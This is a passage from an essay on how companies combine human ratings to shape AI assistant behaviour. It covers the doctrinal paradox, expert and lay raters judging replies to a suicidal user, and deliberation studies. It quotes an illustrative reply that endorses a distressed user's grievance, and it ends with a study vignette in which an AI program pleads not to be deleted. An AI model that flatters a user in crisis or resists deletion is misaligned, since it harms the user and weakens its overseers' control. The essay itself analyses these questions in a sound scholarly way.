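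When only Q holds, the assistant should answer. The premise-based procedure fails if the majority wrongly accepts P and rightly accepts Q. The probability of this is 0.104 × 0.896 = 0.093. A single rater makes the same mistake with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so a majority vote on the verdicts is right with probability 0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16 = 0.931.

| Conditions that hold | Premise-based verdict is right | Conclusion-based verdict is right |
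|---|---|---|
| Both | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Exactly one | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Bovens and Rabinowicz, whose formulas give these figures, explain that the conclusion-based procedure leads in the last two rows because raters can reach the right verdict from mistaken beliefs. If only Q holds, a rater who believes that the harm is real and the information is public is wrong about both, yet she correctly votes to answer. If the verdict must be right for the right reasons, the premise-based procedure does better, by 80.3% to 70.5%, whichever conditions hold.

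How much the reasons matter depends on what the company does with them. If it only wants to settle one request, an error in the reasons does no harm as long as the decision is still right. But the error can spread if the company publishes the reasons or trains the assistant to apply them to new requests.

Overall accuracy depends on how often the conditions hold. If each holds in half of the requests, independently of the other, the premise-based procedure is right 90.1% of the time and the conclusion-based one 89.1%. If each holds in a fifth of them, the figures are 95.5% and 96.3%. With these raters, the two procedures are equally accurate when each condition holds about 38% of the time. The conditions presumably hold far less often than that in ordinary requests to an assistant, but they may hold more often in the requests a company sends its raters if it sends only borderline ones.

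Such averages also don't show which mistakes the company makes. The premise-based procedure misses about 20% of the refusals that the rule requires, compared with 30% for the conclusion-based one, but it refuses more often when only one condition holds (9.3% against 6.9%). A company that worries more about helping a poisoner than about refusing a landlord could prefer the premise-based procedure even where it is less accurate overall.

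The choice between procedures can matter much more in large groups. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time about each condition, and both conditions hold. Only 36% of them will reach the right verdict. With 101 raters, the conclusion-based procedure is then right less than 1% of the time, while the premise-based one is right about 96% of the time. In a very large group, a direct vote misses a required refusal whenever raters are right about each of the two conditions between 50% and 70.7% (the square root of one half) of the time. With ten conditions, raters would need to be right about each more than 93% of the time for a direct vote to reach the right verdict.

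When any one fault is enough to break a rule, the direct vote errs in the opposite direction and is too harsh. Suppose a reply has none of the three faults in the feedback policy, and three raters each judge any given fault correctly 80% of the time. They will correctly clear the reply 72% of the time if they vote on each fault, but only 52% of the time if they vote on whether it breaks the policy.

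These figures depend on the assumption that a rater's errors about different conditions are independent. That is probably untrue of real raters. Hosking and colleagues found that people who disliked a response also marked it down on unrelated criteria. If errors about P and Q tend to occur together, the majorities for P and Q will overlap more, and the two procedures will disagree less often when both conditions hold.

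### Rubrics, comparisons and written principles

*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether the paradox is a serious concern in practice. Nobody appears to have measured how often it occurs in real AI feedback. Its frequency probably depends on how disputed the conditions are. If 80% of a large group accepts each condition, and their answers on the two are unrelated, 64% accept both and the procedures agree. If 60% accept each, only 36% accept both and the procedures disagree. In the example with three raters at 80% competence, the procedures disagree about 10% of the time when both conditions hold and 2.5% of the time when only one does.

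A company that uses a rubric may be following either the premise-based or the conclusion-based procedure. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge checks a response against one criterion at a time and a weighted formula combines the results. The paradox can't arise with a single judge. With several, the company follows the premise-based procedure if it takes a majority on each criterion and then applies the formula. It follows the conclusion-based procedure if it applies the formula to each judge's answers and then takes a majority of the verdicts. The raters see the same form either way.

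The order makes no difference if the company only averages and adds, because averaging the raters' total scores gives the same result as adding up their average scores on each criterion. It matters once the company uses a majority vote, a pass mark or a rule that several criteria must all be met. Adding has its own drawback, as in the rubric that scored helping a stalker as highly as refusing.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers some evidence about that drawback. When researchers trained models on summed rubric scores, the models covered more of the criteria, but their answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, judged by physicians' criteria not used in training. Grouping the same criteria into units that a response had to satisfy in full recovered a third of the loss, and scoring the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. The experiment didn't involve disagreeing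 raters, so it doesn't test the paradox, but it shows that the way of combining criteria can change a model's behaviour even when the criteria stay the same.

Developers can easily lose track of which method they used. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that developers can convert rubric scores into preference labels and train on those. These labels don't show whether they came from majorities on P and Q or from a direct choice between two replies.

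A rubric and a comparison can give opposite results for reasons other than the paradox. Marta might reject the rule and think that serious harm justifies refusal even when the information is public. Or raters might have chosen the reply they liked. The company can check by applying the rule to each rater's answers about P and Q. If the derived verdicts match the raters' direct verdicts but the majorities still conflict, the company has found the paradox. Any dataset that records each rater's overall verdict and answers on every criterion would allow this test.

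The type of task should influence the choice of procedure. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) recommends rubrics where quality divides naturally into criteria that a judge can check, and advises against them where the desired behaviour is holistic. The refusal rule suits a rubric because the company wrote it as two conditions. An instruction like "Be tactful with a grieving user" has no such natural parts, so votes on invented components of tact could produce a verdict that matches no rater's overall judgment.

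Written principles can contradict one another for the same reason. Suppose a company lets the public vote separately on three statements:

- Assistants should protect users who seem to be in danger.
- If assistants should protect such users, they should alert a relative.
- Assistants should alert a relative when a user seems to be in danger.

A third of the voters accept all three statements. Another third accept only the first, because they think protection doesn't require telling anyone. The remaining third accept only the second, because they think protecting users isn't an assistant's job. The first two statements each pass with two thirds of the vote, and the last fails by the same margin. If the company turns every majority into a principle, the assistant must protect the user, must alert a relative if it protects her, and must not alert a relative. To remove the contradiction, somebody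 at the company has to overrule at least one of the majorities.

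## Experts and lay people as judges of appropriate AI behaviour

In the alarm case, the company gave equal weight to three raters' judgments of whether an answer could get people killed, although a fire engineer would know more about that than any of them. Whether the company should have consulted one depends on what it was asking.

Suppose a man named Leo writes to an assistant at one in the morning. He stopped taking his antidepressant on Friday and now feels dizzy and can't sleep. His sister has called him selfish. He says she has never cared about him, and he wonders whether everyone would be better off without him. He asks the assistant not to send him a hotline number because he just wants to talk. In response F, the assistant agrees that his sister doesn't care and offers to keep him company. In response G, it says the night sounds awful, asks him directly whether he is thinking of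 killing himself, explains that stopping the tablets suddenly may have made him dizzy, and gives him the number anyway.

If the company asks people which response they would like to receive, a psychiatrist's answer counts for no more than a plumber's. The people it asks should resemble its users, and a panel of psychiatrists doesn't. If it asks which response is appropriate, we expect someone who has treated hundreds of patients like Leo to be wrong less often than a lay person. But "appropriate" covers several questions, and treating patients prepares a psychiatrist better for some of them than for others.

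| Part of the question | In Leo's case | How the company could check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Can stopping the tablets suddenly cause dizziness? How likely is he to harm himself tonight? | Against medical research and what happened to similar patients |
| Professional standard | What would a competent clinician say to someone who sent this message? | Against guidelines and other clinicians' answers |
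| Moral | May the assistant give him the number after he asked it not to? | No comparable check |

### Doctors who graded the same responses

In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of how AI systems answer health questions. For part of it, physicians read a conversation, a response and one written criterion, and said whether the response met the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians graded each case, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

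Physicians said "met" 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. The physicians disagreed less often than that, but not by a huge margin. Treating every case as if it had two graders gives a kappa of about 0.36. OpenAI reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, presumably calculated differently, and found that a model agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another.

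Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts was specific to the case, and nothing Borgohain and Mariathas measured explained much of it. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation. Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Which physician graded a case accounted for only 2.4% of the variation, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

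Missing information had a clear but small effect on disagreement. Other physicians had marked which requests lacked context or were ambiguous, and the odds of disagreement on these were about 2.5 times the odds on requests with no uncertainty. Requests on which medicine has no settled answer produced no extra disagreement. Leo's message doesn't give his dose, his history or whether he is alone. Two doctors who make different assumptions about these will grade response G differently, and the company could prevent some of that by supplying the details.

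Psychiatrists face the same difficulty with diagnosis. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists labelled case notes, and most of their disagreements were about whether a note contained enough information. When at least one of them chose moderate recurrent depression, both did 92.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for unspecified dementia.

Experts agree much less when they rate a response as a whole or on broad qualities. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the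 share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses:

ICC = variation between responses / total variation in scores

The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. Over all the factors it was 0.27, so almost three quarters of the variation came from differences between raters or noise.

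An ICC can also be low because the responses are all about equally good, which leaves little variation for raters to agree on. The psychiatrists' scores typically differed from their average by only about half a point. The researchers emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide than about attention disorders, but the difference was 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

The psychiatrists disagreed about "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response stated the AI's limits. One gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the strict rater wanted the assistant to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

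*Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar contrast between narrow and broad questions when experts judged AI responses based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Their agreement on how far one particular principle applied reached 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance. When they were asked which principle they preferred, the highest kappa for their agreement was 0.123.

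### What lay raters miss

Response F comforts Leo and endorses his view of his sister. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether people notice the difference between comfort and endorsement. They had GPT-5.6 answer posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice. It answered each post in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist. The friend and therapist versions were both more comforting than the plain version. The friend version also endorsed the poster's account more than the plain version did, while the therapist version endorsed it less and more often offered another way to see the situation.

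Two raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the responses, and 94 American adults without that training judged the same 60 and 30 others. When both trained raters saw a form of endorsement in a response, a majority of the lay raters also saw it in 18 of 30 cases (60%). When both trained raters saw none, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. The lay raters found the friend and therapist versions about equally helpful, with average ratings of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

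A company that asked only how helpful the responses were would therefore learn little about endorsement. But the trained raters weren't a reliable standard either. Their kappa was 0.80 for comfort, 0.69 for offering another view and only 0.40 for endorsement. Agreement between the average lay and average trained scores for endorsement was 0.41, about the same as between the two trained raters. Averaging removes some noise, so this comparison favours the lay raters, but as a group they did better than the missed cases suggest. Individually, they barely agreed with one another on endorsement (an ICC of 0.08).

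Whether F endorses Leo's account is also a factual question, but the answer doesn't determine whether F is appropriate. Chi and colleagues note that agreeing with someone can be right when others have treated him unfairly. They didn't measure what happened to people who received such responses.

### What low agreement implies

Even when a question has a right answer, a fair amount of disagreement among experts is compatible with good judgment. Suppose each physician independently has the same chance p of grading a HealthBench case correctly. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

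P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

If two physicians agree 77.5% of the time, the probability p that each is right is about 0.87 (or 0.13, if we think physicians are usually wrong). With p at 0.87, a majority of three physicians would be right about 95% of the time, so hiring more of them would be worthwhile. The calculation fails if physicians tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

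More psychiatrists would also make average scores steadier. If k raters score each response, the reliability of their average is:

k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

With a single-rater ICC of 0.27, the average of three raters reaches 0.52, and the average of nine would pass 0.75, which researchers usually call excellent. The boundaries score would need 32 raters to reach that level. With enough raters, the company would know psychiatrists' average opinion very precisely. However, if half of them give response G a 4 and half give it a 2 because they have different standards, the average is 3, a score none of them gave. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging is a policy choice because it creates a compromise standard that no clinician proposed.

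They also doubt that further discussion between the psychiatrists would resolve such disagreements, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a clinical philosophy. That may be too pessimistic for disagreements about boundaries. The company could instead ask whether the response says that it comes from an AI and not a professional, a factual question that the strict and lenient psychiatrists would presumably answer the same way. The company would still have to decide whether to require that reminder, a choice it had left implicit in the word "boundaries".

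It is also hard to tell how much of the disagreement reflects differences in philosophy. Each of the three psychiatrists rated each response once, so the researchers couldn't measure how often a psychiatrist would score the same response differently a second time. The psychiatrists also described their approaches after they had finished rating, and may have made their decisions sound more systematic than they were.

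Low agreement among experts doesn't show that lay people would agree more. The computer science students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study reached a weighted kappa of 0.48 when they scored individual responses, compared with 0.27 for the psychiatrists. But the students were scoring ordinary assistant responses that varied widely in quality, which are easier to tell apart.

The experts may be only slightly better than lay people at judging whether Leo is in danger. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which even clinicians who had met their patients predicted suicide only marginally better than chance. "There's no blood test for a good response," one of the three psychiatrists said of the ratings.

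### Whether anyone is a moral expert

Even if everyone agrees about the risk and about what clinicians usually do, the company still has to decide whether the assistant may give Leo the number against his wishes. Moral philosophers seem the obvious people to ask, because they know the arguments and have practice spotting inconsistency.

We would expect that irrelevant details don't change an expert's verdict. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this with trolley problems, in which someone can save five people from a runaway railway car by killing one. In the switch case, he diverts the car onto a track where one person stands. In the footbridge case, he pushes a person into its path.

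Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that people were more likely to judge the two cases morally equivalent if they read the footbridge case first. The order shifted philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect.

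In a follow-up study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. To see whether reflection would improve their judgments, they told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. They also tested the effect of wording, for example by describing the same programme as saving 200 of 800 people or as letting 600 die.

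Philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as the other academics. The delay didn't reduce this susceptibility, and neither did familiarity with the problems, a stable prior opinion or claimed expertise on the issue. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the findings.

An ethicist might therefore judge Leo's case differently after reading about a user who died than after reading about one who stopped seeking help because every reply contained a hotline number. A company can deal with this by showing raters the cases in different orders. The experiments don't show whether philosophers' verdicts are better overall, because trolley problems have no agreed answers to score them against. The comparison group was also highly educated, so the results are weak evidence of how philosophers compare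 with the general public.

Philosophers also disagree with one another. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, she rated how strongly the possible responses bore on four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) and said which response was right. The program needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. An ethicist who puts autonomy first would train it to leave out Leo's number, while one who gives more weight to avoiding harm would train it to include the number. Both versions would come from an expert, so the company would need some other way to choose between them.

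Recent studies comparing moral advice from AI with advice from people measure how well readers receive it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations whose source was hidden. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than those written by people.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) included ethicists among the raters. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and asked people whether his advice or GPT-4's was more useful. Lay people chose GPT-4's 59.6% of the time, MBA students 51.3%, and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%. Only 11 panel members made this comparison, so the result is compatible with experts choosing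 GPT-4's advice anywhere from a third to three quarters of the time.

The study can't show which advice was correct, because "more useful" could mean better reasoned, kinder or easier to follow. In a larger experiment, Meincke and colleagues found that 53.2% of people preferred the human's advice when labels revealed its source, but only 46.3% did when the labels were hidden. If the company asks anyone to judge the ethics of response G, it should hide who wrote the response.

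### Designs that use both groups

A court hears expert witnesses on the facts and leaves the verdict to a jury. A company could likewise ask clinicians about the premises and the public about what to do, which would be a version of premise-based voting with different voters for different questions. The company could combine their answers using the pet-code threshold, F / (F + M), where F is how bad it is to give an unwanted number to someone who is safe, and M is how bad it is to withhold it from someone in danger. The assistant should give Leo the number if the chance that he is in danger is above the threshold. Clinicians can estimate that chance, while F and M are largely moral judgments. If the public thinks withholding the number wrongly is 20 times as bad as giving it wrongly, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%.

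Suppose one psychiatrist puts the risk at 3% and another at 15%. The first estimate favours leaving out the number and the second favours giving it. But if the public thinks withholding the number is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to 2%, and the assistant should give the number on either estimate. Expert disagreement affects the company's decision only when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

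Experts' values can still influence their estimates. A psychiatrist who dreads missing a suicide may estimate the risk at 15% when the evidence supports 5%, and the public's caution is then added to hers. Clinicians should also be able to say they don't know. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), psychiatrists judged accuracy, completeness and safety separately and could answer "unsure" to each.

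People without clinical training may know some of the facts better than clinicians do. Someone who has been suicidal can say what it is like to ask for company and receive a phone number. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and peer supporters have their own experience of care. That experience is evidence about F. A psychiatrist may underestimate F if her patients never tell her about the chats they closed.

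Another design gives more weight to raters who have proved more competent. That works for the dizziness question, because the company can test raters on questions with known answers. For professional standards, the company would have to score raters against other clinicians. The strict psychiatrist would lose influence for being in the minority, even if the assistant ought to identify itself. For the moral question, the company has no scores to weight raters by.

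Jury learning has developers choose the judges explicitly instead of measuring their competence. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a model that predicts how each rater in a dataset would label a new item. A developer specifies the jury's composition, such as six women and six men, and the system fills the seats at random from raters who fit. It predicts and combines their answers, repeats this with many juries of the same composition, and reports the median result.

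"Jury Learning" tested its method on online comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity. It asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, more often on comments that had divided the original raters. Several moderators said they had given more seats to groups with relevant experience or to groups the comments targeted, so they mixed a claim about knowledge with a claim about fairness.

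Suppose the model predicts that 80% of psychiatrists, 30% of people who have been suicidal and 50% of the general public would give Leo the number. A jury with eight psychiatrists and two members from each of the other groups would favour giving it by about 8 votes to 4. If the jury instead had eight people who have been suicidal and two members from each of the other groups, it would oppose giving it by about 7 votes to 5, so the developer's choice of jury decides the outcome.

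Gordon and colleagues accept this and argue that ordinary training also involves choosing a jury, but the choice is not disclosed. They want developers to publish the jury's composition so that others can challenge it. They also warn that a developer could exclude a group on purpose, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. The jurors never see the new item, so their votes are predicted. These predictions were closer to people's actual ratings than the standard classifier's output was, but were still off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

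The choice could also depend on where the assistant is used. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a crisis service could give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits crises. A general-purpose assistant can't easily do this, because its next user could be either curious or desperate. They recommend that clinicians state their approach before rating, and that developers treat strong disagreement as a reason for caution or human review instead of averaging the ratings.

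### Expertise and authority

Even if psychiatrists know best what the assistant should do, it doesn't follow that they should decide. David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In a 2006 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he asked the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more say in politics, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The inference needs a further principle that connects knowledge with the right to rule.

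Estlund grants in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that the question of what makes someone boss sometimes has a satisfactory answer. But he thinks expertise justifies authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to all reasonable people, and some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates judge better than others. Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us".

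Estlund's test gives different results for different parts of Leo's case. Hardly any reasonable person would reject a psychiatrist's claim to know what happens when people stop antidepressants suddenly. But someone who was once treated against her will could reasonably doubt that psychiatrists know best when to override a person's wishes. So the test supports relying on clinicians for the facts, and perhaps for professional standards, but not for the moral decision.

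Estlund was writing about laws that the state enforces, whereas Leo can ignore a phone number, so the objection is weaker when the assistant only offers information. It is much stronger if the company wants the assistant to alert his sister or the police without his consent.

A company can reply that it has to answer for harm. If Leo dies after response F, his family won't be satisfied to hear that most raters chose it, especially if psychiatrists had warned against it. The company can't pass that responsibility to an anonymous crowd whose members face no consequences for a bad verdict. A clinician who approves a crisis policy under her own name may put her licence at risk. This accountability is a good reason to let clinicians veto responses they consider dangerous, and the company can accept it without claiming that their expertise gives them authority over Leo.

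But people who expect to be blamed for deaths, and not for users who give up on getting help, will tend to include the number every time. One psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study worried about responses so cold or generic that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. The researchers add that excessive caution may do the most harm to people with little access to professional care. A company that gives clinicians a veto therefore also needs to find out what happens to users like Leo after they receive the number.

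## How discussion changes preferences and judgments

Most of the raters described so far answered alone. A company could instead let Daniel, Priya and Marta argue about the novelist's chapter and then ask each of them again. Political theorists call this deliberation, which means that people exchange information and reasons before they answer a question or answer it again.

Discussion can make votes on preferences work better, but it can also make a group's judgments worse. The evidence therefore only partly supports the common view that discussion suits judgments, because people can correct one another's mistakes, and that voting suits preferences, because nobody is mistaken about what they like. The political philosopher David Miller (2003) draws a similar contrast between a conception of democracy that adds up individual preferences and one that uses open discussion to reach an agreed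 judgment.

### What can change in a discussion

According to *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, a review by List (2017), people in a discussion may learn facts, notice implications of their own beliefs, reconsider which reasons matter, and start to see themselves as members of a group. These changes should affect Daniel's two answers differently.

If Daniel judges the flattering response A appropriate only because he thinks literary agents are patient, learning that they aren't should change his judgment, though he may still enjoy A. Learning new facts also changes many preferences, because people often want one thing for the sake of another. In List's example, someone who learns how nuclear and coal power affect the environment may switch from preferring one to preferring the other while caring as much about a clean environment as before.

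Marta might then remind Daniel that he objects to flattering a founder who is about to borrow money. This tells him no new fact, but the comparison may change his verdict on the novelist's case. His taste for A needn't change, although the comparison might spoil his enjoyment of it.

If Daniel learns that the writer has quit her job to write, he has a reason to reconsider what she needs to hear, but no reason to start liking criticism. He might accept the frank response B as a concession for her sake, but his taste would not have changed.

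Daniel might also change his answer to avoid being the odd one out, which is a bad reason to change either his preference or his judgment. But other people's verdicts can be evidence about whether his judgment is right, while their dislike of A gives him no comparable reason to stop liking it. Suppose all three raters independently have a 60% chance of being right about whether A breaks the company's rule, and Priya and Marta both disagree with Daniel. The odds that he is right are 1.5 to 1.5², or 2 to 3, so he should switch. If Marta only repeated what Priya said, the odds are even.

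| What Daniel learns | What he likes | What he thinks an assistant should give |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact | Changes if his liking depended on a false belief | Should change if the fact matters to the verdict |
| A new reason | May change if he comes to see the response differently | Should change if the reason is good |
| How the response affects other people | Needn't change | Should change if those effects matter |
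| That most others disagree | Needn't change | Should change if they are competent and judged independently |

All-things-considered preferences belong in the right-hand column.

### Single-peaked preferences

When the three raters ranked the responses by liking, their votes formed a majority cycle. Suppose they discuss the responses and realise that they disagree about how critical a reply should be. They place the responses on a line from praise (A) to criticism (B), with the spelling-only response E in the middle. Daniel wants praise, and he now sees that E, which gives no opinion, is closer to what he wants than B, so he moves E above B.

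| Rater | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel | A, B, E | A, E, B |
| Priya | B, E, A | B, E, A |
| Marta | E, A, B | E, A, B |

A ranking is single-peaked on a line if the person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Daniel's first ranking wasn't single-peaked on this line, because he put the middle option last. After the discussion, all three rankings are single-peaked. E now beats both A and B, and A beats B, each by two to one, so the cycle is gone, though nobody has changed favourites.

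The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always produces a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd and their rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked when the options can be placed on a line so that each voter likes options less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. If the voters are ordered by their favourites along this line, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. In a vote between her favourite and any option to its left, she and everyone to her right choose her favourite, and together they are a majority. The same is true in reverse for options to its right. If we remove the winner, the remaining rankings are still single-peaked, so we can find second place the same way, then third.

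Arrow's theorem no longer applies, because the voting rule doesn't have to handle every possible combination of rankings. Voters also gain nothing by lying. Daniel, for example, can't pull the result toward A by exaggerating, because he is already on A's side of the middle voter.

E is a compromise, which is attractive if the raters reported what they like. But if they judged what an assistant should give, a reply's being in the middle is no reason to choose it. For example, a reply without an opinion might be the worst answer to a writer who asked for one.

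List (2002), in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, distinguishes agreement on the answer from meta-agreement, which is agreement on what the issue is. The raters reached meta-agreement. People who discuss energy might likewise agree that they face a trade-off between cost and the environment, with coal at one end, wind at the other and natural gas in between. One person might still prefer coal and another wind, but both would now rank gas second.

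Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, doubt that meta-agreement is as modest a requirement as it sounds. People have to settle on one dimension, place every option on it in the same order, and rank the options by distance from their own preferred position. That leaves little room for someone who thinks the issue is a different one. Marta might care mainly about whether the assistant respects the writer's request, which a scale from praise to criticism doesn't capture.

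### Evidence from deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts, and answer the interview questions again. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) uses nine such polls to test whether discussion makes rankings more single-peaked. The polls covered thirteen issues, most of them about electricity supply in Texas.

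For each issue, the researchers looked for the line that suited the most participants and calculated

S = m / n

where n is the number of participants and m is the number whose rankings are single-peaked on that line. S is 1 if one line suits everybody. It is two thirds for Daniel, Priya and Marta before their discussion, which is the lowest possible value for three options if nobody reports a tie.

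They measured agreement on the answer separately, by squaring the share of participants who had each option as their favourite and adding the squares. The result is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same favourite.

| Issue | S before | S after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing property tax between towns, New Haven | 0.515 | 0.803 | 0.318 | 0.308 |
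| Electricity policies, customers of the Texas utility WTU | 0.374 | 0.496 | 0.543 | 0.276 |
| Airport expansion, New Haven | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.553 | 0.501 |
| Head of state, Australia | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.385 | 0.475 |
| Monarchy, Britain | 0.651 | 0.647 | 0.482 | 0.487 |

S rose by an average of 0.101 across all thirteen issues. It rose by 0.134 on the ten issues that had received less public attention and fell by 0.006 on the three prominent ones (the airport, the Australian head of state and the British monarchy). Agreement on the favourite option increased on only four of the thirteen issues.

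In the New Haven discussion of tax sharing, participants changed their views a great deal. The options ranged from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing. The number of participants who ranked voluntary agreements first rose from 14 to 51, and that option replaced state incentives as the one that a majority preferred to each of the others. Participants were as divided as before over which option was best, but a single ordering of the options along a line now fit the rankings of 80% of them, up from 52%.

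People could also produce tidier rankings by copying politicians they trust, without understanding the issue any better. To check this, List and colleagues split participants into halves by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. S rose by 0.147 in the better-informed half and by 0.052 in the other half. On the Australian question, it rose from 0.793 to 0.878 in the better-informed half and fell from 0.860 to 0.682 in the other.

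This suggests that learning matters, but nobody assigned participants to learn more or less. Well-informed people may organise their opinions better anyway. An experiment within the New Haven poll provides stronger evidence that the discussion itself had an effect. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax sharing first. Most or all of the rise on tax sharing came in the part of the weekend when each group discussed it.

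Participants ranked policies and goals, and the questions didn't separate what they wanted for themselves from what they thought right, so in many cases their answers were probably all-things-considered preferences. The polls therefore support discussion as preparation for a vote on preferences, the opposite of what we would expect from the common view. If the pattern holds for AI, discussion should organise opinion most on questions people have hardly considered, such as what an assistant may remember, and less on questions they have argued about for years.

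### Small groups on factual and moral questions

When people discuss a factual question, researchers can check whether the discussion made their answers more accurate. For *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people at a live event questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's individual answers, even when it included only four groups.

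Several separate discussions can be better than either one large discussion or none. Suppose nine raters each have a 60% chance of judging a response correctly. If they vote privately, the majority is right 73% of the time. Suppose that talking raises a group's chance of being right to 70% but leaves its members with a single shared opinion. One discussion among all nine is then right 70% of the time, which is worse than the private vote. If three groups of three talk separately and then cast one vote each, the majority is right 78% of the time. The company has kept some of the independence that Condorcet's jury theorem requires. (If talking raised the figure to 80%, the single discussion would beat the private vote too.)

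*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) used almost the same design for moral questions. At one event in Buenos Aires and another in Vancouver, 3,288 and 582 people respectively rated actions from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable) and said how confident they were. The actions included an abortion in the twentieth week of pregnancy and parents smothering a crying baby to save the rest of the family from soldiers. Groups of three then had two minutes per case to agree on a rating, or to write an X if they couldn't. In Buenos Aires, participants afterwards gave new private ratings.

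Groups agreed more often when their members' initial opinions were close. They also agreed more often when the member with the middle opinion was confident and the member least accepting of the action was not. The middle member had the most influence on the group's rating. Navajas and colleagues call confident people with middle opinions "confident grays" and think they act as mediators who can argue both sides with conviction.

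Discussion also changed some participants' private opinions. Among those who had started at an extreme, 45.5% changed their rating after the discussion, compared with 12.8% in a control group of 98 students who rated the cases twice without discussing them. In groups that had agreed, the new private rating of the person at one end depended partly on where the person at the other end had started, but there was almost no such influence in groups that had failed to agree.

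But a joint answer doesn't always reflect a change of mind. In other experiments, people who judged moral dilemmas together in groups of four or five were more willing to sacrifice someone for the greater good than they were in private, before or afterwards. A company that records only the group's answer could mistake a polite compromise for a shared judgment.

In one case, a laboratory has built an AI program that talks fluently and appears to be self-aware. The researchers follow the laboratory's protocol and delete the program every night, even though it says it is afraid and asks them not to. In Buenos Aires, the average private rating of the deletion rose from 6.6 before discussion to 6.8 after it, and the average among groups that agreed on a rating was 7.2. In Vancouver, the private average was 7.2 and the group average was 8.1.

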